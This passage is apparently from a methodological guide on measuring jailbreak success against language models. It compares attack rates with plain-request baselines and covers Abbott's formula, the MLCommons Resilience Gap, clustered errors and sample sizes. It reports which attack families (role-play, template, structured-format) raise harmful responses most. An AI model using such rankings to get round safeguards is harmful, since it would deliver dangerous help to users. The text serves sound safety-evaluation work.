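A blind review of the flagged responses by several people would give better evidence. The reviewers would record separately whether each response is coherent and whether it gives real help with the request. If most flagged responses are coherent and helpful, the model can produce harmful answers even if it refuses when the request is sampled only once.

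The number of flags per request would also help. If the judge flagged 0.7% of responses at random, only about 3% of requests would get three or more flags in 100 tries. Random errors would almost certainly not explain a request with ten flags. The judge could still be consistently wrong on that topic, so someone would have to read the responses. Nguyen and colleagues report only whether each request succeeded at least once, so readers can't check this from the published results.

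Lowering the temperature is a less reliable test. It should reduce incoherent text, so successes that persist at a low temperature are more likely to be real. But successes that disappear could have been either incoherent text or real compliance, because a lower temperature also makes a model that usually refuses less likely to comply.

The experiment has other limits whichever explanation is correct. It covers one small model from 2023, and nobody repeated the whole procedure to see how much the results vary. The 50 requests overlap, with three asking for help hacking government databases, so they provide less information than 50 unrelated ones. The paper lists a fixed seed of 0 and doesn't explain why the 100 responses differed. Something must have varied, because 100 identical responses would have given the same result as a single try.

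*The Instability of Safety* found that newer small models can also refuse plain requests inconsistently. The baseline for a current model could be higher or lower than Llama 2's, so a tester has to measure it for each model.

### How a control changes the reading of an attack

Nguyen and colleagues' results for Vicuna show that an attack success rate can be misleading without a control. Under the rubric judge, plain requests succeeded 24% of the time. The PAIR attack succeeded on 34% of requests, so it added at most a modest amount. An attack that translates requests into less widely spoken languages succeeded on only 6%, which is worse than using no attack.

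The translation attack had four responses per request, compared with one for the plain request, and still did worse. Giving the plain requests four tries could only have widened the gap. The attack did poorly partly because Vicuna often translated the request back into English instead of answering it.

PAIR could use up to nine responses per request, so its lead of five requests out of 50 might be due to the extra tries. Sending the plain requests eight more times would close the gap if five of the 38 that failed the first time succeeded. Five successes would be expected if each of the 38 had a p of slightly less than 2%.

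A control can also change which model seems more affected by an attack. PAIR scored 34% on Vicuna and only 20% on Qwen3 8B, but no plain request succeeded on Qwen3 in a single try. PAIR therefore seems to have made a bigger difference to Qwen3, although the same mismatch in budgets applies.

### How the choice of requests sets the baseline

A high baseline can mean that a model is unsafe or that the requests aren't very harmful. In the comparison of 17 jailbreaks, single-response baselines ranged from 31% to 52% across models and reached 80% to 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. The adult content category, for example, included a request for tips on using dating apps.

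Other requests were ambiguous. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with the ten requests in the political category would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two. Several were questions about whether the model *could* do something prohibited, not requests to do it. The comparison had reported attack success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but answers to such questions provide little evidence about either model's safety.

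Mild requests also limit how much an attack can raise the success rate. If a model already answers 90% of the requests in a category, even a perfect attack can raise the rate by only 10 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues' list mixes severe requests, such as bomb-making instructions, with milder ones, such as a video game that glorifies war. Some of Vicuna's 24% baseline may come from the milder requests, but the paper doesn't report results for each request.

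One way to address this problem is to remove every request that models answer without an attack. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) built its test set partly this way. It first dropped whole categories, such as lobbying, because models almost always answered those requests. It then removed any remaining requests that models didn't refuse, and manually excluded vague or unanswerable ones.

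The resulting list is useful for comparing attacks, because most successes on it require a jailbreak. But it no longer represents harmful requests in general. Readily answering a request for dangerous help is among the most serious failures a test can find, and this filter would remove the requests that reveal it. A developer who used only the filtered list could report a very low baseline for a model that often gives harmful answers to ordinary users.

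Filtering on a single response also misses many of the requests that sometimes succeed. Suppose that 60 of 100 requests never succeed and the other 40 have p = 20%. Sending each request once and removing the successes would eliminate about eight, leaving 92 requests, about 32 of them with p = 20%. The per-response baseline would fall only from 8% to 7%, and the any-of-20 baseline from about 40% to 34%. The tester therefore has to measure the baseline again after filtering. This takes new responses, because every remaining request failed in the old ones, which would give a baseline of zero.

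Choosing requests by reading them is safer than choosing them by how a model responds. Before running anything, reviewers can check each request against a written policy and keep it only if a helpful answer would clearly violate that policy. This removes mild and ambiguous requests but keeps harmful ones that the model answers even without the attack. The tester can then record the plain-request results for each remaining request to help identify those that succeed only with the attack.

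## Subtracting the baseline from the attack rate

A tester with a baseline rate and an attack rate for the same requests can subtract the baseline from the attack rate, take their ratio, or use a formula that entomologists developed for testing insecticides. The choice matters most when the baseline is very low or very high.

The table gives an invented example with six requests, each sampled ten times as a plain request and ten times under an attack. The last two columns show the chance of at least one success in five tries, calculated with the unbiased estimator.

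| Request | Harmful, plain | Harmful, attack | Any-of-5, plain | Any-of-5, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0% | 77.8% |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 50% | 100% |
| 6 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 99.6% | 97.6% |

Averaging over the six requests gives the following rates and comparisons:

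| | Plain | Attack | Difference | Ratio | Abbott's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-response | 10.0% | 36.7% | 26.7 points | 3.7 | 29.6% |
| Any-of-5 | 24.9% | 70.8% | 45.9 points | 2.8 | 61.1% |

### The difference and the ratio

The difference is the easiest figure to interpret. In the example, the attack adds about 27 harmful responses per 100. This is useful to a developer who wants to know how much extra harmful output to expect if people start using the attack. However, the difference doesn't account for how many requests the model refused at baseline. A rise from 0% to 10% and a rise from 85% to 95% are both 10 points, but in the second case the attack broke two thirds of the baseline refusals.

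The ratio of the attack rate to the baseline rate is how many times as often the attack succeeds as the plain request. It is useful when the baseline is low but well measured, for example when a developer wants to know whether an attack makes a rare failure twice or 20 times as common. With few baseline successes, the ratio is very unstable. If an attack succeeds 20% of the time, the ratio is 40 when one of 200 plain requests gets a harmful response, 20 when two do, and undefined when none do.

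High baselines instead limit how large the ratio can be. If plain requests succeed half the time, no attack can have a ratio above 2. The ratio also depends on whether the tester counts harmful or harmless responses. In the example, the attack makes harmful responses 3.7 times as common but harmless ones only 30% less common.

### Abbott's formula

Some insects in an insecticide trial would have died anyway. Suppose 20% of untreated insects die, compared with 60% of treated ones. The insecticide can't take credit for the first 20%, but it also had no chance to kill those insects. Of the 80% that would have survived, it killed half, so its effectiveness is 50%. This correction comes from Abbott's *A Method of Computing the Effectiveness of an Insecticide* (1925), a three-page paper in the *Journal of Economic Entomology*. For an attack on a language model, the formula is

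(attack rate − baseline rate) / (1 − baseline rate).

The result is the share of otherwise refused cases that the attack breaks, counting any harmless response as a refusal. In the example, 90% of plain responses were harmless and the attack raised the harmful rate by 26.7 percentage points, so it broke 26.7/90, or 29.6%, of the refused cases. This equals 1 minus the ratio of the harmless rate under attack to the harmless rate without it.

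Abbott's formula suits comparisons between models or categories with different baselines, because it accounts for how much the attack could have raised the success rate. When the baseline is near zero, the formula gives almost the same result as subtracting the baseline from the attack rate. A tester should apply it to average rates rather than to individual requests, because the denominator is zero for any request that always succeeds without the attack.

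Abbott's formula assumes that an attack never prevents a success that the plain request would have had. This is reasonable for insecticides, which don't save insects that would have died anyway, but an attack on a language model can do worse than the plain request. Nguyen and colleagues' translation attack on Vicuna scored 6% against a baseline of 24%, so the formula gives −24%, which makes no sense as a share of refusals broken.

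A positive result can also be wrong, because the attack's losses can partly cancel its gains. Suppose the baseline is 20%, and an attack breaks a quarter of the refusals but blocks half of the successes. The attack rate is then 30%, with 20% from broken refusals and 10% from the remaining baseline successes. Abbott's formula gives 12.5%, half the true share of refusals broken. The simple difference, 10 points, is still correct as a net change.

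One way to look for such losses is to count how many responses change from harmless to harmful under each attack, and how many change the other way. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) propose this in *AILuminate Security*, which describes an earlier version of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. They interpret many changes in both directions as a sign that a model's ordinary safety and its resistance to attacks are largely independent.

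With one response per prompt, random sampling can produce the same movement. If an attack has no effect on a request with p = 50%, a quarter of the request's pairs of responses will still change from harmless to harmful, and another quarter from harmful to harmless. A tester therefore needs repeated responses to tell whether an attack makes a particular request less likely to succeed. In the example, request 6 fell from five successes to four, which could easily be chance.

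The judge's errors also affect the three comparisons differently. Suppose the true rates are 10% for the baseline and 30% for the attack, and the judge catches every harmful response but also flags 5% of harmless ones. The observed rates are then 14.5% and 33.5%. The ratio falls from 3 to 2.3 and the difference from 20 points to 19, but Abbott's formula gives 22.2% with both pairs of rates, because the false alarms reduce the share of responses judged harmless by the same proportion in both conditions. If the judge instead misses a fixed share of harmful responses and flags no harmless ones, the ratio stays the same and the other two figures shrink.

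### How the number of tries changes the comparison

Across the six requests, subtracting the single-response baseline of 10.0% from the attack's any-of-5 rate would inflate the difference by about a third, from 45.9 to 60.8 points, because the sampling budgets don't match.

Even with a matched budget, the difference depends on k. Suppose p is 1% for every plain request and the attack raises it to 5%.

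| Tries per request | Plain | Attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.0 points |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% | 30.6 points |
| 50 | 39.5% | 92.3% | 52.8 points |
| 500 | 99.3% | practically 100% | 0.7 points |

The attack is equally strong in every row. The difference is small in the first rows because neither method succeeds often, and small in the last rows because both almost always succeed. A tester who reported only the 500-try figure would conclude that the attack is useless, which is true for someone willing to send a request 500 times but not for someone who would send it fewer times. It is therefore best to report the difference at several values of k, including 1.

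In this case, a more stable measure is the number of plain attempts that have the same chance of success as one attempt with the attack, which is about five whatever the value of k. When requests differ in p, this number varies between them, but a tester can still find how many plain attempts match the attack's success rate at a given k.

### How uncertain the adjusted figure is

The difference between two uncertain rates is also uncertain, and with only six requests the uncertainty is large. Because each request appears in both conditions, the tester can calculate a difference for each one: 0, 10, 20, 50, 90 and −10 points. The mean is 26.7 and the standard deviation is 37.2, so the standard error is 15.2 (37.2/√6). A 95% t-interval extends 2.57 standard errors on each side of the mean, from about −12 to 66 points.

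The data are thus compatible with anything from a slight reduction in harmful responses to a 66-point increase, including no effect. Request 5 accounts for more than half of the total increase, and without it the mean would be 14 points. More responses to the same six requests would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the variation is between requests. The interval for the any-of-5 difference, about 3 to 89 points, barely excludes zero, and a t-interval is a rough approximation for six such uneven values, so six requests can't settle whether this attack works.

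The margin of error for a rate corrected with Abbott's formula has to include the uncertainty in the baseline. Rosenheim and Hoy (1989), in *Confidence intervals for the Abbott's formula correction of bioassay data*, criticized researchers who corrected the average but kept the variance of the uncorrected data, which makes the result look more reliable than it is. For example, suppose the attack rate is 40% and the baseline is 20%, each based on 200 independent responses. The attack rate has a margin of error of about 7 points. Abbott's formula gives a corrected rate of 25%, and the correct margin for that figure is about 10 points.

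Estimating the baseline and the treatment effect in a single model can work better than correcting the data first. Caprio, Malaquias and Reisig compared the two approaches on 200 simulated insecticide datasets, and the joint model fit better in 196 of them by a standard measure. They suggest that the deaths among treated insects also contain information about how many would have survived without treatment. Results from weak attacks that barely change a model's behavior may likewise contain information about the baseline, so joint estimation might help in a test that covers several attacks of different strengths.

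### The Resilience Gap

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* is the most prominent recent test to include the comparison in its main result. It sends 264 requests, 24 for each hazard category, to eight open-weight models, with and without jailbreaks. Both conditions use the same generation settings, judge and scoring rules, and each response comes from a separate conversation.

The Resilience Gap is the share of harmless responses to plain requests minus the share of harmless responses under attack. It equals the harmful rate under attack minus the harmful rate for plain requests. The table gives the published rates for some of the eleven hazards and for all eleven combined, and adds the ratio and the result of Abbott's formula.

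| Hazard | Plain | Attack | Resilience Gap | Ratio | Abbott's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 points | 10.7 | 15.3% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 points | 4.9 | 14.7% |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 points | 1.6 | 10.0% |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 points | 1.2 | 5.0% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 points | 0.9 | −3.3% |
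| All eleven hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 points | 1.7 | 8.5% |

Attack success rates were about the same for violent crimes and sexual content. The models almost always refused plain requests about violent crimes, so attacks account for nearly all of the harmful responses in that category. For sexual content, attacks did not, on average, raise the rate of harmful responses above the plain-request baseline.

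The paper correctly warns that hazards with high baselines have less room to get worse. But Abbott's formula adjusts for this and gives nearly the same results, so lack of room explains very little of the pattern. The paper's main explanation is that the models refuse plain requests about violent crimes and weapons most often, which leaves more refusals for an attack to bypass. Judge error could also contribute. The attack rates for all eleven hazards lie between 14.78% and 22.66%, and a judge that often misread the unusual responses attacks produce would push the rates together like this.

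The average of 7.57 points also covers attacks of very different strengths. Role-play and template attacks had a mean harmful rate of 35.7%, about 25 points above the overall baseline. Attacks that wrap the request in a structured format reached 32.8%. Encoding tricks, direct instructions to override the rules and small changes to the text had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, so they added at most 4 points. An attacker can choose the strongest method, so the average understates what a well-informed attacker could gain.

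### What the MLCommons baseline rests on

The paper doesn't state how many responses it collected for each plain request, but the published rates suggest one per model. With 24 requests and eight models, each hazard has 192 combinations. All eleven baseline rates match a whole number of responses out of 192, and those numbers add up to 234 out of 2,112, which is the published overall rate of 11.08%. With two responses per combination, all eleven counts out of 384 would have to be even to produce these rates, and the chance of that is about 1 in 2,000.

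The baseline of 1.56% for violent crimes therefore appears to come from three harmful responses out of 192, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 4.5%. The interval should be wider, because the 192 responses come from only 24 requests, and a single badly chosen request could have produced all three harmful ones. The increase under attack is too large for this uncertainty to explain, since even a baseline of 4.5% would leave a gap of 12 points. The ratio of the attack rate to the baseline is much less certain, and could be anywhere from about 4 to 31 even if the attack rate were exactly right.

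The decrease for sexual content could be due to chance. The baseline is 39 out of 192, with an interval from about 15% to 27%, which includes the attack rate of 17.67%.

The benchmark compares per-response rates, so having only one response per model to each plain request makes the gap less precise but doesn't bias it. The paper calls the 24-request baseline the smallest sample in the process and the easiest to enlarge.

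MLCommons started with about 12,000 public prompts and tried them on 12 models. It kept only prompts to which at least two models gave a response judged unsafe, ranked these by how many models responded safely, and took the top 75 in each category. Two reviewers then chose 24 from each 75, preferring short, clear requests that were easy to rewrite. This procedure excludes requests that never succeed and favors those that most models refuse, so the 11.08% baseline is not an estimate of how often these models answer harmful requests in general.

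The screening also shows that a single round of responses predicts the next one poorly. Every request about violent crimes had succeeded on at least two of the 12 screening models, or 17%. At that rate, about 32 of the 192 baseline responses would have been harmful, but only three were. The eight models in the benchmark may be safer than those 12. Selecting prompts by their results also picks out chance successes and the judge's false positives, most of which would not recur.

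### Models that did better under attack

Three of the eight models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative Resilience Gaps, meaning they gave a smaller share of harmful responses under attack than to plain requests. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had a small positive gap of 3.3 points. The three smallest models had a mean gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones averaged about zero. The overall gap of 7.57 points therefore doesn't describe either group well.

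The paper calls the finding that larger models resist attacks better preliminary. The benchmark separates the two groups at 31 billion parameters and counts Gemma 4 31B, which sits at that boundary, as large. Moving it to the other group would lower the smaller models' mean gap to about 16 points or less. Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the small models, helped generate the prompts for one attack and was one of three models that the team used to choose the attacks' settings. The paper acknowledges that Qwen's gap may be too high as a result.

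In the earlier version, Goel and colleagues tested 39 text-only systems on 1,200 requests, and every system's safety score fell under attack. The mean gap was 19.8 points, compared with 7.57 in the later version. This decrease is not evidence that models have become safer, because the two versions differ in models, requests, attacks and judge.

The 2026 paper offers several explanations for the negative gaps, which its data can't tell apart:

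- The model recognizes the form of the jailbreak and refuses, whatever the request is.
- The model fails to decode or follow the rewritten prompt, so its answer is harmless by accident.
- The model gives a harmful answer in an encoded or unusual form, and the judge fails to understand it.

Failure to understand the prompt seems unlikely to be the main reason, because it should affect small models more than large ones, and the small models had the largest gaps. It may still explain why the encoding attacks had so little effect. A gap of −2 or −3 points could also easily be noise, since each model appears to have given 264 plain responses, which puts the margin of error at about 4 points for a baseline near 11%.

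Testers could separate these explanations by reading a sample of the harmless responses under attack. A refusal, a confused off-topic answer and encoded instructions are easy to tell apart once someone decodes them. Testers could also apply the same attacks to harmless requests, as Zhang and colleagues did, to see whether the model is reacting to the format. MLCommons is considering a similar test to separate refusals triggered by the jailbreak's form from those triggered by the request itself.

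Refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak isn't necessarily a flaw. It may affect few ordinary users, since people rarely have a good reason to send a harmless question in the form of a known jailbreak. But a negative gap then reflects how well the model recognizes familiar attacks, and an attack in an unfamiliar form might still work.

### Why the difference isn't enough

Dangerous instructions are still harmful when a model gives them to anyone who asks, but subtracting the baseline leaves that harm out. A model that answers every harmful request has a baseline and an attack rate of 100%, so the difference is zero, the same as for a model that never answers any. Abbott's formula doesn't help, because for the model that always answers it gives zero divided by zero.

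Subtraction can also mislead in less extreme cases. Suppose an attack raises the success rate from 0% with plain requests to 20% on one model, and from 60% to 70% on another. The second model has half the gap but is far more dangerous with or without the attack.

The difference can even grow when a model becomes safer. If a new safeguard cuts a model's baseline from 10% to 2% and its attack rate from 30% to 25%, the model is safer with and without the attack. But the difference grows from 20 points to 23, and the result of Abbott's formula rises from 22% to 23%. A developer trying to minimize either number would have a reason to reject the safeguard.

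MLCommons avoids this by grading each model's harmful rate separately in the two conditions, so a model can't improve its grade under attack by doing worse on plain requests. The top grade requires a harmful rate of 0.1% or less, and the other grades depend on how the model's rate compares with that of a fixed reference model. Because a system that does nothing is perfectly safe, the paper also recommends looking at a model's capabilities alongside its safety results.

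Goel and colleagues add that even the attack rate doesn't measure risk. An attacker needs only one success, so any rate above zero could mean nearly the same danger. This argument is strongest for information that does its damage once released, such as a weapon design, and weaker for harms that grow with volume, such as hateful messages, where the per-response rate matters more.

The baseline and attack rates therefore need to appear side by side, with the difference as a third figure instead of a replacement for them. A complete comparison would give:

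- the per-response rate in each condition, with the number of harmful responses behind it
- the any-of-k rate in each condition, at the same values of k
- the difference for each pair of rates, with an interval that treats requests as paired
- the number of requests on which the attack did better than the plain request, worse, and the same

The last item takes little space and shows whether Abbott's assumption is plausible. In the six-request example, the attack did better on four requests, worse on one and the same on one. If the attack rarely does worse and the baseline is more than a few percent, Abbott's formula is worth reporting too. The ratio is worth adding only if the baseline includes enough harmful responses, perhaps a few dozen, that one more or one fewer would hardly change the ratio.

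## Choosing the number of requests and repeats

A tester who can collect 1,000 responses per condition could send 1,000 different requests once each or 100 requests ten times each. Using 1,000 different requests gives a more precise average success rate, but only repeating requests can show how often an attacker who keeps trying would succeed.

### Two sources of error in the average

An average rate can be off because another list of similar requests would have had different values of p, or because the same requests would have got different responses in another run. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, give a formula with one term for each. For n requests with m responses each,

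variance of the average = V/n + W/(nm).

V is the variance of p between requests. W is the mean of p(1 − p), which measures how much responses to the same request vary. The standard error is the square root of the total.

Suppose the mean rate is 10%, with V = 0.015 and W = 0.075, as in the earlier Beta example.

| Requests | Responses to each | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
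| 100 | 1 | 100 | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.95 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.47 points |

With 100 requests, sampling ten responses per request instead of one halves the error. Adding another 9,000 responses to the same requests hardly helps, because repeats don't reduce V/n, which alone gives an error of 1.2 points. Sampling one response to each of 1,000 different requests gives a smaller error than sampling ten responses to each of 100.

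How much information a repeat adds depends on the model. In model A from the first section, each request always succeeds or always fails, so W = 0 and repeats add no information. In model B, every request has the same p, so V = 0 and a repeat is as informative as a new request. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises increasing m until W/m is much smaller than V. It also warns against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise. This changes the model's behavior and can turn variation within requests into variation between them, which repeats can't reduce.

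New requests also take time to write and review. If preparing one uses as much of a fixed budget as c responses, the most precise design has m = √(c × W/V) responses per request. With c = 20 and the values above, m is 10.

For any-of-k rates, the tester needs at least k responses per request, or a model to forecast the rest. Once m reaches k, adding requests becomes useful again. In the example, 100 requests with ten responses each would give an any-of-10 rate of about 45%, with a standard error of 5.0 points. Doubling the requests would reduce the standard error to 3.5 points, about what unlimited responses to the original 100 would give. The rule is therefore to add requests for the average rate, and repeats for any-of-k rates and measures of consistency such as the flip rate.

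The formula assumes that responses are independent once the requests are fixed. Zhang, Cai and Chen's data suggest that this can fail. They sampled four open models 50 times on each of 12,187 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. If each run contains one response per question, the formula predicts a gap between the best and worst of the 50 runs of about 1.2 points for Qwen 2.5 7B and 1.5 for Ministral 8B. The paper reports 1.3 and 1.5. For Llama 3.1 8B, the formula predicts about 1 point, but the paper reports 10. Random sampling is very unlikely to produce a gap that large, so something probably affected whole runs at once. Testers can check for this by comparing the average rate across runs.

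Adding requests or repeats will not correct for a judge that is systematically more lenient toward one model than another. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that this part of the error shrinks only with more judges.

### New requests or the same list

The standard error should include the term V/n only if the tester wants to draw conclusions about requests that aren't on the list. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on all similar questions.

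Only W/(nm) contributes to the variance for the fixed list. With 100 requests and ten responses each, the standard error is 0.87 points for the list itself and 1.5 for similar requests in general. A developer can use the smaller figure to check whether a safeguard lowered the success rate on a standard list, but a claim about how the model handles harmful requests in general needs the larger one. *New Report*, a NIST web summary, notes that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not in generalized accuracy.

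Even the larger figure is calculated as if the list were a random sample of some wider set of requests, which few lists of harmful requests are. MLCommons, for example, screened its requests by how models had responded to them. A standard error does not account for the difference between such a list and what attackers actually ask.

A tester can estimate V and W from the counts if each request has at least two responses. If x is the observed share of harmful responses to a request, the average of x(1 − x) × m/(m − 1) over all requests estimates W. Subtracting W/m from the variance of the x values then gives an estimate of V.

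### How many requests a comparison needs

The same reasoning shows how large a test has to be to detect a given difference between the attack and the baseline. Let D be the variance, between requests, of the attack's p minus the plain request's p. By Miller's formula, a test with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level needs

n = 7.85 × (D + W₁/m + W₂/m) / δ²

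requests, where W₁ and W₂ are the values of W for plain requests and for the attack. Suppose D = 0.04, W₁ = 0.05 and W₂ = 0.10, and the tester wants to detect a difference of 5 points.

| Responses per request in each condition | Requests needed | Total responses in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 597 | 597 |
| 5 | 220 | 1,100 |
| 10 | 173 | 1,730 |
| Unlimited | 126 | unlimited |

More repeats can partly make up for a short list of requests, but the test then needs more responses in total. With fewer than about 126 requests, no number of repeats would give the test the intended chance of detecting the difference. A tester can roughly estimate D, W₁ and W₂ from a pilot test or earlier results.

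### Why repeats are not extra requests

A spreadsheet with ten responses to each of 100 requests has 1,000 rows, and many statistics programs will treat these as 1,000 independent observations unless the analyst specifies that the rows are grouped by request. In the example, this would give a standard error of 0.95 points instead of 1.5, so the 95% interval would be too narrow for a claim about new requests. With 100 responses per request, the program would report a standard error of 0.3 points instead of 1.25.

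The error is so large because responses to the same request resemble each other. Their correlation, ρ, is V/(V + W), or one sixth in the example. This makes the variance 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent responses, a factor survey statisticians call the design effect. With m = 10 it is 2.5, so 1,000 responses give the same precision as 400 independent ones. Adding more repeats of the same 100 requests can never give more precision than 600 independent responses would.

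Clustered standard errors account for this. The tester calculates one as follows:

1. Code each response as 1 if harmful and 0 if not, and subtract the overall rate.
2. Add up the results for each request.
3. Square these totals, add the squares together and take the square root.
4. Divide by the total number of responses.

If every request has the same number of responses, this gives almost exactly the same answer as calculating one success rate per request and treating those rates as the data, as in the six-request example. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, can do the clustering automatically.

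Requests can also resemble each other. Miller's largest correction came from a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where clustering by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. A list of harmful requests has the same problem if it includes several versions of one request, like the three about hacking government databases in Nguyen and colleagues' list. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of such similarity in a mathematics test. A small model's average score on 100 problems varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.65 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.24 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Closely related requests should therefore go into one cluster together with all their responses.

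Another method is the bootstrap, which works for ratios and Abbott's formula as well as averages. The tester draws n requests at random from the list, with replacement, keeps all of each request's responses from both conditions, and recalculates the result. The tester repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Drawing individual responses instead of whole requests would repeat the mistake of treating the 1,000 rows as independent.

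Bootstrap intervals can be unreliable when there are few clusters. In Qiu's test with ten templates, the 95% intervals contained the right value only 85% of the time. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items, and his software reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15.

### Hierarchical models

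A hierarchical model estimates the average rate, the spread of p between requests and each request's p together. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, describes such models for AI tests. In a simple version, each request's log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal an overall average plus an amount specific to that request, drawn from a bell curve whose width the model estimates from the data. More levels can represent hazard categories, attacks or target models.

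The model moves each request's estimate towards the average, most strongly when the request has few responses. The Beta example uses a different distribution but shows the same effect. A request with no successes in ten tries gets an estimate of 0.5/15, or 3.3%, instead of zero, and one with five successes gets 5.5/15, or 37%, instead of 50%. This is useful when a category has only 24 requests, or when some requests have more responses than others.

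Keller and colleagues tried this kind of statistical model on 22 language models and three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, it gave average scores similar to those from simpler methods, with narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. It also separated variation between questions from variation within them. The language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. Their answers to the same question were more consistent on the table-reading set, while scores varied less between questions on the logical-fallacy set. An attack tester could use the same method to learn whether a 10% success rate is closer to model A or to model B.

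These advantages depend on the assumed shape of the distribution and, when data are scarce, on the tester's starting assumptions (priors). Luettgau and colleagues say that their models give stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points, while Arawjo considers such models hard to fit to small samples. Both can be right, since an estimate can be stable mainly because the priors determine it. The clustered standard error is simpler and usually sufficient for one attack on a list of equally sampled requests. A hierarchical model is worth the extra work when the test covers several categories or models, or when the number of repeats varies.

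### Small tests and rare successes

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that tests with fewer than a few hundred items are often too small for this approximation. In their simulations with 100 items, these 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

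That simulation used success rates from across the whole range, and the problem is worse for rare failures. Suppose the true rate is 1% and a tester sends 100 requests once each. The tester has a 37% chance of getting no harmful responses. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% and misses the true rate. The "95%" interval therefore contains the true rate at most 63% of the time. Bootstrapping doesn't help, because every resample of 100 zeros is also 100 zeros.

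Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian interval based on a Beta distribution, for single responses to independent requests. Standard software can compute both. With no successes in 100 responses, the Wilson interval is 0% to 3.7%. For the MLCommons baseline of three harmful responses in 192, it is 0.5% to 4.5%, whereas the usual formula gives −0.2% to 3.3%.

Neither interval accounts for repeated responses to the same request. In the simulations with clustered data, clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters worked well at every size, but the comparison favored it because the simulated data came from the same distributions that it assumed. A rough alternative is to divide the number of responses by the design effect and use the result in the Wilson formula. With a design effect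 of 2.5, for example, 1,000 responses would count as 400.

### What zero successes can rule out

If a request produces no harmful responses in 100 independent tries, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p, the chance of a harmful response on each try, is below about 3%. This is because the chance of 100 harmless responses is (1 − p)^100, which equals 5% when p is 2.95%. For m tries with no harmful responses, the limit is about 3/m.

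This is a weak guarantee against a persistent attacker. If p were at that limit, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts, because the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker has less than a 5% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts, the tester would need about 58,400 responses to that one request, all harmless.

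The limit also applies to one request at a time. If 100 requests all had p = 3%, about five of them would produce no harmful responses in 100 tries each. A tester who looked at those five alone might wrongly conclude they were safer than the rest.

Suppose instead that 100 requests each produce 100 harmless responses. With no successes in 10,000 responses, the average p on this list is below about 0.03%. The upper limit for similar requests in general is still about 3%. If 3% of such requests always succeeded, a random list of 100 would have a 5% chance of including none of them. Repeating the requests on that list more times would not find the ones it missed.

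### Stopping at the first success

A tester can save money by repeating each request only until the first harmful response. This works for an any-of-k rate if the tester allows at least k tries per request, because the rate depends only on whether a harmful response appears within the first k tries. But stopping early makes per-request probabilities hard to estimate.

If sampling stops at the first success, the obvious estimate of p is 1 divided by the number of tries. A request with p = 10% needs ten tries on average, but 10% of the time it succeeds on the first try, which gives an estimate of 100%. The estimate averages −p × ln(p)/(1 − p), which is 25.6% for p = 10% and 4.7% for p = 1%. Limiting the number of tries to 20 would hardly change the 25.6% figure.

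Dividing total successes by total tries creates the opposite error when requests differ, because it underestimates the average success rate. If one request has p = 50% and another has p = 1%, they need 2 and 100 tries on average for one success. Two successes in 102 tries give a rate of about 2%, but the average p is 25.5%. The pooled rate is too low because nearly all the tries come from the harder request.

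The simplest remedy is to choose m in advance and collect all m responses to every request, even after one succeeds. This also leaves more responses to check if the first success turns out to be a judge error. If a test has already stopped at first successes, a hierarchical model can still use the data, as long as it treats each request's result as one success after a known number of failures.

Testers who need to save calls can instead use a stopping rule based on precision. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) adds responses until the interval narrows to a width set in advance. This suits common failures better than rare ones, because intervals near zero are narrow. After about 35 responses, all harmless, a Bayesian interval is less than 10 percentage points wide, although p could still be several percent. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) checks a Bayesian stopping rule by running all 2,000 trials and comparing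 the full results with those at the point where the rule would have stopped. A tester can do the same on a few requests before relying on such a rule.

### Testing in two stages

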